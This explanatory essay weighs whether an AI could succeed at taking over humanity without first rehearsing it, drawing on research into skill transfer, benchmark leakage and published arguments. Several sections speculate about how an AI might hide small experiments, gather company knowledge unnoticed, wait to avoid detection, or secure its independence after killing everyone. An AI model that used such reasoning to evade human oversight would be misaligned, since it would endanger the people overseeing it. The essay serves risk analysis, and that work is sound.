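# Novel composite tasks and the objection that an AI could not practise a takeover

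## What the objection says and what would count as an answer

In an AI takeover, one or more AIs gain lasting control over humanity against its will. People who study the risk ask whether an AI would want such control and whether it could get it. The no-practice objection concerns only the second question. The objection is that an AI would fail at a takeover because machine learning depends on practice, and an AI could not rehearse something nobody has ever done.

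The usual reply is that AI systems already complete composite tasks that were absent from their training, apparently by combining skills they learned elsewhere. A composite task requires several skills, and some of its steps depend on the results of others. On this view, a takeover would be another unfamiliar task, though a very hard one. Both sides' arguments depend on how AI systems learn and how far their skills transfer to new tasks, so experiments can settle much of the dispute.

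### The argument in steps

1. AI systems become competent at a task through many scored attempts at it, or at tasks very like it.
2. No AI has carried out a takeover, and none could safely try. A practice run is an attempt at the whole task, or a close copy, whose failure the AI can survive and learn from. A failed takeover would probably lead people to shut the system down or alter it.
3. Competence at other tasks does not carry over far enough to make up for the missing practice.
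4. So a first attempt at a takeover would probably fail.

Few writers defend all four lines of the objection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports the early ones. The blogger juggins, replying to comments on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, argues that existing knowledge cannot help with anything radically new, but concludes that a superintelligent AI with this limit would be more dangerous, because of its accidents. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* lays out much the same objection in order to reject it.

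Evidence from novel composite tasks challenges premise 3. Someone can accept that skills come from practice and that nobody can practise a takeover, but still think that practice on other things would be enough. The words "far enough" are important because skills might carry over well and the attempt could still fail, if the task has many steps and one bad slip ends it.

### How a model gets its skills

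A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pre-training. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result, a "base model", as having a broad stock of information. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly by having it imitate worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. In RL, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

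*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes an example of the trial-and-error stage. The researchers, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model with publicly available weights, on 1,700 tasks with eight attempts at each. Hidden tests scored each attempt by the share of requested features that worked, but an attempt scored zero if it broke anything in the existing software that the tests covered. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other seven at the same task and reinforced the better ones.

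That comparison shows why premise 1 is plausible. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. All eight attempts get the same score with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸, and the model learns nothing from a batch of equal scores. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens 43% of the time when *q* is 10% and 66% of the time when *q* is 5%. At one success in a thousand, the same formula gives 99%. Trial and error is therefore close to useless on a task the model almost never completes, unless somebody can split the task into parts and give credit for each.

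Pre-training complicates the premise, though, because a model learns from many accounts of other people's attempts, including failed ones, at things it has never tried. How much these accounts help is debatable. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study from ByteDance's research group Seed, notes that written records tend to leave out the trial and error behind experts' results, and that private records and internal tools never enter training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise stresses that much of what organisations know is tacit.

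A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and sometimes copies of itself to call on. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can still improve as results accumulate in that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. It matters to the objection because it lets an agent practise after training has ended.

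### Four grades of novelty

"The AI had never seen this task" can mean very different things.

The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a known task, such as parking in a street the driver has never visited. She has parked many times before, so her success does little to answer the objection.

The next grade is a new combination of known skills. For example, someone who has cooked for a family, kept a budget and organised parties might cater a wedding for the first time. Each part is familiar, but the menu now depends on the budget, and the timetable depends on the menu. Success at this grade is called compositional generalization, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines, roughly, as systematically recombining elements learned earlier to handle new inputs made up of them.

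A new environment with hidden rules requires more than old skills. If a traveller joins a card game whose rules nobody explains, her old skills help her guess the rules, but she has to work them out from what happens when she plays a card.

Tasks at the far end depend on facts no one has. A couple who open the first Ethiopian restaurant in a small town can't look up whether the neighbours will come back. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* gives the physical example of an unfamiliar pinball table with worn bumpers and an uneven surface. The commenter argues that even a very intelligent player couldn't study a photograph of the table and then play expertly from the first ball, because the photograph lacks the necessary information. The post's author replies that sensors could supply the missing facts without a single game. Both points seem right. Together they narrow the problem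 to missing facts about the table, and playing is only one way to get those facts.

Performance also differs between the grades in experiments. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained a tiny model on Sudoku-like puzzles, each with a few extra rules from a pool of 49. They then tested it on new puzzles under familiar sets of rules, on new sets of familiar rules, on pairs of rules that had never appeared together, and on rules it had never seen. Under new combinations of rules, the model solved 99% of puzzles when given a symbolic description of the rules and 95% when given two solved examples instead. For unseen rules built from components that had never occurred together in training, the model did worse with the description than with no information at all, while the examples still helped. A model with about a million weights is poor evidence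 about one with a trillion, but the result is a reason not to assume that success at one grade means success at the next.

A takeover would presumably involve every grade at once, including facts about how particular people would react, so showing that skills combine answers only part of premise 3.

### What can stand in for a rehearsal

An agent that succeeds at an unfamiliar task may still have had plenty of practice of some kind. Four sources of feedback can partly replace a practice run.

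The most obvious answer is training on similar tasks. The model that Mehta and colleagues trained also improved on six outside benchmarks, one of which consists of software projects far larger than anything in the training set. This is some evidence that skills transfer, but only between closely related kinds of programming.

An agent that has not practised a task can also learn by trial and error while doing it. *EdgeBench* gave agents at least twelve hours on each of 134 long tasks and tracked their scores throughout. Agents that kept their accumulated experience did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, so the gains did not come merely from making more attempts. Learning this way is possible only when the agent can still complete the task after early failures.

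A task is checkable if the agent can find out privately and with little effort whether an attempt worked. A programmer can run tests before anyone sees the code, and a mathematician can run each step of a proof through a proof checker. *EdgeBench* separates this kind of checking from outside judgment. Agents can test their work freely in their own workspace, and a separate judge applies hidden criteria only when they submit it.

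The last source is simulation. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of games against itself, because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator of chess. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts this with self-driving cars, where a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round could grow. A simulator also contains only the facts somebody put into it, so a player who practised on a simulated pinball table without the worn bumpers would be unprepared for how the real bumpers behave.

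A success counts against the no-practice objection only to the extent that the agent lacked these kinds of feedback. An agent might write a program of an unfamiliar kind, run it against its own tests fifty times, repair it after each failure and then hand in a working version. The task would be new, but the agent would have rehearsed it fifty times. If it had written the program once, with no way to run it, the same result would be much stronger evidence against the objection. But if an AI could privately check some part of a takeover, successes with private checking would be fair evidence about that part. We should therefore discount only for feedback that the agent had in the test and would not have in the real attempt.

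### When a test only looks new

Most evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark problem is new to a model only if it wasn't in the training data, which can't be assumed because developers train on much of the public internet. Leaked test questions act as undisclosed training on similar tasks, so a model that is recalling answers can appear to be combining skills.

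*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: exact copies of test items, paraphrases of test items, and items from the same source, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

Exact copies of test questions in training data can be easy to detect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through the test set, producing further questions and solutions that were not in its input. In one problem it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost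 only 1.5 points. The adjustment is crude because a model might have solved some leaked items unaided, and reworded copies are not counted.

A model can also appear insightful because it has seen leaked information. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 considered the parameter anyway, and its written reasoning showed that it was drawing on information from the software's release notes. Faulty tests, by contrast, make models look less capable than they are. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI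 had recommended, are also broken. Failures on such tasks don't support the objection.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to catch than exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. For every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, they found at least one training item that posed essentially the same problem. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies they had found for the two programming benchmarks they checked. They also trained the model on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but these are a weak control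 because the model was close to guessing on them from the start. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalization for this pattern, in which a model gets better at one benchmark's kind of question but not at the wider skill. Using a newly published benchmark does not avoid the problem if its questions are reworded versions of old ones.

One way to expose the problem is to alter familiar tasks and see how well an AI still does on them. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered versions are harder, and both agents still solved most of them.

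## The case that an untried plan would fail

People who make the no-practice objection draw different conclusions from it. Some predict that a first attempt at a takeover would fail. Others predict only that an AI would need years to prepare, or that people would see it preparing, and this delay or warning would protect people only if they used it.

### Know-how and failure

The argument from juggins begins with the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A person can memorise a book about swimming and still sink. When people talk about intelligence, juggins argues, they care about know-how, which an agent acquires by acting, failing and trying again. A more intelligent agent still has to learn this way, because there is always a harder task to fail at.

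Training can disguise the problem, because developers can give an AI as many attempts as they like at tasks they can simulate. The AI may become superhuman at those tasks while remaining clumsy at real-world tasks that nobody can simulate, a shortfall juggins calls the incompetence gap.

Thinking harder about old data would not always be enough. As an example, juggins gives quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles, which nobody could have derived from nineteenth-century data. The example is imperfect, because well before 1900 physicists had measured the light given off by hydrogen, which the physics of the day could not explain. But they were still a long way from a theory, and they needed later experiments to rule out most of the wrong guesses.

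One reader objected that people invented schools and books to spare each other failures. The reader suspects that existing records contain a great deal of know-how that nobody has extracted, and that this may be enough to work out how to do many things no human has tried. In reply, juggins agreed that knowing facts reduces the number of failures a learner needs, but said that most theoretical knowledge comes from people trying things and writing down what happened, so none would exist for something radically new. Since juggins also accepts that learned methods sometimes work the first time on new cases, the argument applies to a takeover only if a takeover is radically new rather than an unfamiliar combination of things people have done before.

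The same reader suggested that an AI could think for the equivalent of a thousand years and then make a hundred different first attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. But plans that come from one AI would probably share a mistake, and in that case making many attempts would help less than it seems to.

Another reader suggested that an AI could make up for the lack of practice by simulating the world. One set of numbers describes a million identical molecules, so a few measurements are enough to simulate them. The AI could then use simulated molecules to model cells, use the cells to model people, and so on up to the whole world. The proposal is weakest at the step to people, because people, unlike molecules of one kind, are not identical. A few measurements would therefore not be enough to model them, and a takeover would need an accurate model of people.

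In juggins's view, an AI would make many mistakes, but people would still not be safe. An AI might botch a takeover in a way that lets humanity survive, but juggins expects defeating humans to stay at the edge of a superintelligent AI's abilities only briefly. Accidents worry juggins more, because nobody could spot an AI's errors in work that no human understands, such as very advanced physics.

### Knowledge that thinking cannot supply

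Dean W. Ball, a former adviser on AI at the Trump White House, reaches a much stronger conclusion. In *2023*, an essay from 2026, he argues that an AI that wanted to take over the world would fail even if there were no AI-specific safeguards.

Ball does not doubt that machines will become more intelligent than people, and suspects it will happen within a decade. Ball's argument depends on the difference between intelligence and knowledge. Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent being finds better patterns, or finds them faster, but still needs the data. Ball imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would invent all of modern science.

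Even a being with excellent data cannot predict some outcomes. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to let it run. Ball gives the example of a dry, mountainous planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. No intelligence could work out exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years in less time than the water takes to form them. Cells, animals and economies can also behave this way, although Ball adds that not every interaction with them does. People mostly learn about such systems through experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is.

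Other facts exist, but not anywhere an AI could read them. Ball's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows. Some of the rest can't be written down, because no single employee knows it and only the organisation as a whole can do the work.

Ball believes a takeover would involve too many steps that need money, hidden knowledge or dealings with unpredictable systems, and too many procedures that include human oversight. The argument depends on the combination of these obstacles, not on any one of them.

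The planet example doesn't fully support Ball's argument. A farmer who settles there can manage without an exact map of the future rivers, as long as she knows that water runs downhill and can move her fence if a stream turns up in the wrong place. Irreducibility rules out exact forecasts, but an agent that can observe and adjust often does well without them. It's a serious obstacle only to a plan that has to be right in detail from the start.

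*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 reply to Ball on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would not have to be all-knowing to defeat humans, only better than humans, who face the same unpredictable world. One commenter added that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. These comparisons are partly fair, since history's conquerors had no exact forecasts either. But most of them had fought smaller wars first, so their success doesn't show that anyone can do without practice.

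The reply also describes a hypothetical later world in which AI does almost all jobs, including those in the armed forces, laboratories and the media. An AI in that position would need no untested scientific breakthrough to take over. Ball, too, has imagined a future in which much of America's critical infrastructure depends on AI. This answer is better than the first, because an AI that had run such systems for years would be well practised at running them and would hold much of the knowledge that Ball describes as scattered. But the answer depends on that later world, and gives no reason to think that a new AI, with little experience of the world outside its training, could succeed.

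Another commenter on the reply thought that both sides were really arguing about how much useful work intelligence can do. Some things are too difficult even for someone very clever who works very hard, and the two sides disagree about whether a takeover is one of them. Ball gives good reasons to think that it would be hard. Concluding from this that "it would still fail" requires knowing how the difficulties add up, and Ball offers no way to estimate that.

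### Practice that only deployment can supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) asks whether AI systems that took over AI research could quickly make themselves superintelligent at everything without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks they couldn't, because it's "impossible to get good at most things without practice", and they can practise very little besides programming in a data centre.

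The first evidence that an untried plan would fail is that AI abilities are uneven. Reed sees models that are good at whatever they have practised, whereas if training built a single general ability, their skills should improve together. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, describes each task as a week's work for an engineer trying to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills do not spread far by themselves. The transfer that Mehta and colleagues found counts slightly against that view, but it was only within programming.

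For most tasks, Reed continues, the text that models learn from describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Computer code is an exception because the text is the work. Anthropic's model Claude writes compellingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but, according to Reed, isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. There is no comparable archive of people closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group. An AI that learned from far fewer examples than today's models would still have this problem, because for many tasks there are no examples.

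Reed also does not believe that simulation could provide what is missing. An AI researcher in a data centre would have only a test to judge whether its successor had become better at, say, winning elections. Tests are imperfect even in programming, where Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts. The essay is therefore named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some of the necessary information doesn't even exist yet. For instance, buyers reveal what they want only when they choose, an idea Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed describes spending weeks on a plan for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finding the plan useless after five minutes.

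An AI might make up for its lack of practice by learning extremely fast once it meets the real world. Reed answers that its makers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best. This is the weakest step in the argument. The agents in *EdgeBench* already improved over many hours by learning from their own results, and a learning method might carry over to new subjects even where particular skills do not. Reed's argument is stronger for facts about how particular people will react, because no learning method can supply those facts before the people have reacted.

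Reed says outright that superintelligence is possible, but predicts that it will arrive through years of use across the economy rather than suddenly in a laboratory. One commenter replied that this is hardly an obstacle, since companies will keep deploying AI in the easiest industries first and its ability to generalise will grow as they do. That seems right, and it fits what Reed expects. If the argument holds, it should reassure people about a new AI confined to a data centre, but not much about one that has spent ten years negotiating contracts and managing staff.

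### Experiments that people might notice

titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that anyone planning to take over the world would have to forecast how people everywhere would respond, and perhaps solve enormous engineering problems. Many of the unknowns would take massive experiments to settle, and those experiments could expose the AI. If it skipped them to stay hidden, its plan might still contain a fatal mistake.

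In *The bullseye framework* (2023), an earlier essay, the computational physicist titotal gives reasons for thinking that experiments would be necessary. Some problems are too big to calculate. The Schrödinger equation describes how the particles in a piece of matter behave, but solving it exactly for even a few atoms would take more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and they have to experiment to learn whether an approximation is good enough. For other problems, the necessary information is missing. Nobody, however intelligent, can read a chat log and reliably guess the writer's computer password on the first try. According to titotal, every plan for world domination would contain steps of these kinds, which would make a takeover slower, more prone to error and easier to detect.

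The journalist Timothy B. Lee defended a similar view in an exchange with readers of the newsletter Understanding AI. A million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, Lee wrote, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Every simulation leaves things out, and only a comparison with a real launch shows whether they mattered. A supplier might also have given the wrong specifications for a part, so that the simulated rocket didn't match the real one.

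A reader answered that even a completely new skyscraper design stands up the first time, because engineers have good models and plenty of past data. They don't put up prototypes and watch them collapse. The reader asked why, if better data can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, it could never reduce the number to zero.

An untried plan can sometimes succeed, but skyscrapers are a favourable case. Engineers know their materials well and allow generous safety margins, whereas a rocket has to be light and so runs close to its limits. A takeover would be worse than either in one respect, because people who learned of the plan could change their behaviour in response. It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that a dangerous AI could run some tests and still succeed, provided it needed few enough and did them quickly enough to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it.

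Lee thought that collecting unwritten knowledge would attract attention too. If a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably become suspicious and tell them to stop answering. Another reader pointed out that large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails. But a fraudster may need only one careless employee, while an AI seeking this kind of knowledge would need many long conversations, some of them with workers who cannot put what they know into words. Lee's argument assumes that the questions come from a stranger, though. A company that uses an AI for its daily work explains its business to that AI all the time and sees nothing odd in the questions.

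### Skills an AI would need afterwards

A takeover might also create tasks that the AI had never done before. The research group AI Impacts applies the objection to a scenario in which an AI suddenly kills everyone on Earth. The AI would still need electricity, but the people who ran the power stations and made the replacement parts would be dead. Its chips would wear out in roughly five to seven years. Making new ones involves a few specialised companies in different parts of the world, whose engineers learn much of their craft through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found that craft difficult to copy.

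AI Impacts grants that an AI might be able to do all this work alone. But unless it had tried, its future would depend on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk without removing it, because most people have good hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. The AI could test itself first, but people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could try to persuade the existing workers to carry on, but it would need a great many people in many countries to cooperate.

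This argument is narrower than the others. It applies only to an AI that kills everyone and has goals for the distant future. An AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, and an AI that took control but left people alive could keep the engineers at work. So even if AI Impacts is completely right, the argument makes only one kind of takeover less attractive to the AI.

A commenter on the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) complained that it makes no effort to look at the problem from the AI's side. The commenter argued that someone who wanted to solve the problem would soon notice partial solutions, and would ask how long an AI would need people, not just whether it would. Replies to the LessWrong copy of the post suggest that an AI capable of killing everyone at once would probably have seen the difficulty and secured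 its independence beforehand. It might start with enough automated industry to spend years learning how to repair and extend it, or it might keep some people around, perhaps for generations.

The claim about detection also has a gap, because people have to suspect an activity as well as see it. AI Impacts notes that humans might ask an AI to show that it could reproduce without help, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Ordinary automation would seem far less dangerous. If companies put AI in charge of chip factories and power stations one at a time to save money, the AI would get its practice in full view, without having to deceive anyone.

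### Whether an AI could afford to wait

If an AI delays its takeover, as arguments such as Reed's predict, the delay protects people permanently only if something goes wrong for the AI while it waits. According to titotal, a plotting AI cannot wait forever, because people might discover its plans, shut it down for some other reason or ban AI altogether, and a rival AI with different goals might overtake it. Some AIs would therefore act too early and fail, which would alert everyone else. Using a simple numerical model, titotal argues that the most overconfident AIs would act first.

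A commenter on *The bullseye framework* objected that if one AI fails to end the world, people will build a more capable one and the danger will return. In reply, titotal said that a later AI would face a harder task. If an AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would impose regulation, pay for research and tighten security. Humanity would win if the difficulty of a takeover rose faster than the abilities of AI.

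This depends on there being a failure for people to learn from. The reader who pressed juggins about books and schools expects people to become less careful without one, because each quiet year will seem like evidence that AI is safe. They could both be right, since a visible attack would make people more careful and a long calm would make them less careful, and an AI that waited and did its work well would produce that calm.

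The model also fails, as titotal admits, if an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming so fast that no weaker AI has time to attempt a takeover and fail. Reed's argument is a reason to doubt this could happen, because an AI that has to learn most skills by using them in the world can't acquire them all in a few weeks.

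## The case that known skills can stand in for practice

People who reject the no-practice objection usually agree that an AI could not rehearse a takeover. They doubt that it would need to.

### The argument from familiar steps

A family that emigrates for the first time can't rehearse it. But the parents have sold furniture, filled in forms and packed boxes before, so only the combination is new. They can work out the order of the steps by thinking, without first getting it wrong. They need the visa before they buy plane tickets, because a refusal would make the tickets useless. They will still make mistakes. If the flat they rented turns out to be damp, they can stay in a hotel while they look for another.

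An AI's plan for a takeover might be new as a whole even if the AI had done each step many times in other work. The AI would use general reasoning to choose and order the steps, and would repair its mistakes as it went. On this view, the lack of a rehearsal lowers the odds of success but does not make success unlikely.

How far it lowers them depends on which mistakes the agent can undo. A family that sells its house and then fails to get the visa can't simply take the house back. Emigrating is also easier than a takeover because other people don't organise to prevent it. The argument also depends on an AI's separately learned skills working together the first time, which researchers can test by experiment.

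*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* gives a general reason why reasoning could replace practice. A rule of thumb is a claim that a certain action, in a certain environment, tends to achieve a certain goal, so anyone who knows the goal and how the environment works has all the information needed to work out the rule. Someone who has just learned tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good opening square without first losing a few games. According to the post, practice seems indispensable only because it is often the easiest way to find out how an environment works.

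Someone can have all the information and still be unable to use it, though. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but in most positions no one can calculate it, and AlphaZero needed millions of games against itself to learn to find strong moves. A takeover would be much more like chess than like tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to think through, and the AI wouldn't have a complete set of rules.

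A commenter complained that the post names no major engineering feat that people achieved without practical experience. The author replied that someone could build a rocket that worked the first time by learning the physics from small experiments, some of which needn't involve rockets. Engineers don't do this because it would cost far too much. The author thus concedes that the experiments are necessary, but the reply still matters for the no-practice objection because small experiments that look unrelated to the final goal would be easier to hide than a full rehearsal.

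The author also argues that existing data contain more than people have extracted from them. AlphaFold, an AI from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data that biologists already had. But those data included more than 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, which gave AlphaFold solved examples of the same problem, and no such examples exist for an AI takeover.

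### Why broad training might produce good planners

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra explains how training could produce this kind of general reasoning. Cotra imagines a company that trains an AI called Alex on a wide range of tasks, including programming, games and business advice. She assumes that Alex becomes extremely capable and explains why it would probably cope with unfamiliar situations.

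A model that must predict many kinds of text very accurately does better by learning how causes lead to effects, how objects move and how people think, and that knowledge still applies in situations its training never included. It could rely on memorisation if it had to predict only one kind of text, such as a newspaper's wedding announcements, or on crude statistics if rough predictions were enough. Trial and error on varied, difficult tasks encourages the same kind of learning. Cotra also expects developers to deliberately train for inventive long-range planning, because they want AI that can do scientific research.

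This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the effect goes. The uneven abilities that Reed describes suggest that today's models have learned general principles in some areas but not others. Cotra's own expectations are also closer to Reed's than the story implies. Alex learns most of its skills in a laboratory because that makes the argument easier to explain. Cotra thinks the first AI systems able to transform the world will more likely build on years of experience that earlier versions gained by working in it.

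In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, observes that people invented language, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy without anyone giving them new training data. He expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that learns the way a brain does, and that such an AI could do the same.

Byrnes does not expect this of language models, which he thinks get most of their ability from imitating human writing. He doubts that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to play in, would build up a civilisation's worth of knowledge. He allows that a model might invent a new mathematical concept, but doubts that it could then spend months building on that concept, because the new knowledge would exist only in the text in front of the model and not in its weights. When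 Liron, the interviewer, pressed him on whether a takeover would require this ability, Byrnes said he didn't know.

Human history is weaker evidence than it first appears. People managed without a teacher, but they practised all the time and discarded many methods for every one that worked. Byrnes adds that if human-level AI is possible, so are a million copies that think a hundred times faster. Lee's point about rockets applies to those copies too, since they would still need to build and test.

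The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In *The Problem* (2025), it argues that an AI could not complete the long, complex tasks companies want it to do by following a script, because unexpected events keep disrupting plans. The AI would need a general skill at foreseeing obstacles and getting round them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* goes further, claiming that an AI able to do the equivalent of years of original scientific work would already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it was not superintelligent.

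MIRI's point about long tasks is the best reason here to think that practice on other tasks could be enough. A company that trains an AI to run a year-long project is training it to recover from setbacks, whatever the project is about. Stockfish is a poor example of skill carrying over to new tasks, since its skill does not extend beyond chess. And a scientist whose experiment fails can usually run another the next week, so even an excellent AI scientist might have little experience of tasks that allow only one attempt.

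### Rehearsals for the Moon

People sometimes answer the no-practice objection with the Moon landing. Evolution shaped the human brain roughly as training shapes a model, and during that time nobody's survival depended on flying a spacecraft. Yet the first crew that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the landing among the complex technical feats that people have got right on the first try. But he adds that people generally manage this by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need.

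NASA did this thoroughly. Uncrewed Surveyor probes had already landed on the Moon and shown that the ground would bear a spacecraft's weight. Apollo 8 carried a crew around the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March. In May, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and then climbed back. When Apollo 11 launched in July 1969, the main steps no crew had yet performed were the final descent, the touchdown, the work on the surface and the take-off.

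The crew and the flight controllers had practised even those steps in simulators. Less than two weeks before the launch, one exercise set off a computer alarm that the controllers did not recognise. They wrongly called off the simulated landing, and afterwards drew up a list of alarms with the right response to each. When similar alarms went off during the real descent, the controllers knew that the crew could carry on. But the computer was steering the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders, a situation nobody had rehearsed, and Neil Armstrong took over the controls and flew past it.

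The Moon landing is good evidence that a mind can master something far from anything that shaped it, but not that it can do so without practice runs, because Apollo 10 was as close a copy of the real mission as NASA could fly without landing. NASA could also recover from its failures. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts, and engineers redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it. If people caught an AI in a failed rehearsal for a takeover, they might not let it try again.

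### Two bombs and one test

The atomic bombs of 1945 are a better test of the argument, because the United States used one of the two designs without ever having detonated a bomb of that type. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. Guns were an old technology, and the physicists had measured in the laboratory how uranium behaved as it approached a chain reaction. They could also test the gun separately. They were confident enough to skip a full test, but they also had so little of the right kind of uranium that a test would have used up most of it.

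The plutonium bomb had to use explosives to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from every side, which nobody had done before. The physicists did not trust their calculations enough to use it untested, so they set one off in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the test called Trinity. They bet beforehand on the size of the explosion. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, but the real figure was above 20,000 tons.

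The nuclear device tested at Trinity worked the first time, after a long series of experiments on its parts, although Trinity is usually cited as an example of why people need full tests. The physicists succeeded without a rehearsal, but they could not know beforehand that they would. That uncertainty is a serious handicap for an agent that can make only one attempt, because it has to decide whether to go ahead.

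An earlier episode shows how theory can mislead even experts. The physicists had first planned to use the gun design for plutonium as well. In 1944 they measured plutonium from a nuclear reactor and found that, unlike the tiny samples they had studied earlier, it would start to react too soon and spoil the explosion, so they dropped the plan. If they had relied on theory and those samples, they would have built a bomb that failed.

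People can sometimes skip a full rehearsal if they understand every part well, can test the parts under realistic conditions and know how the parts will affect one another. Some pieces of a takeover might meet these conditions, particularly those that involve only software. Pieces that depend on how people behave fit much less well, because people who discover a plan can react to it.

### The first critical try

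The worry about single attempts is more familiar as a worry about people's efforts to make AI safe. Alignment means giving an AI aims that fit what its makers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", in a passage that Carlsmith's essay quotes. He means the first time that people run an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems before then, but after a failure nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky thinks people would work out a solution within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

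Carlsmith finds the phrase "critical try" slippery. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try, because you would die if someone had poisoned it. You couldn't learn from being wrong, but you have no reason to worry, because poison is so unlikely. Having no second chance makes failure worse but not more likely. People can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI in an unsuccessful takeover attempt. Carlsmith therefore thinks much of the concern rests on a separate claim, that tests with lower stakes cannot teach people enough.

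MIRI makes that claim in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to take over, and such an AI has no real opportunity to do so.

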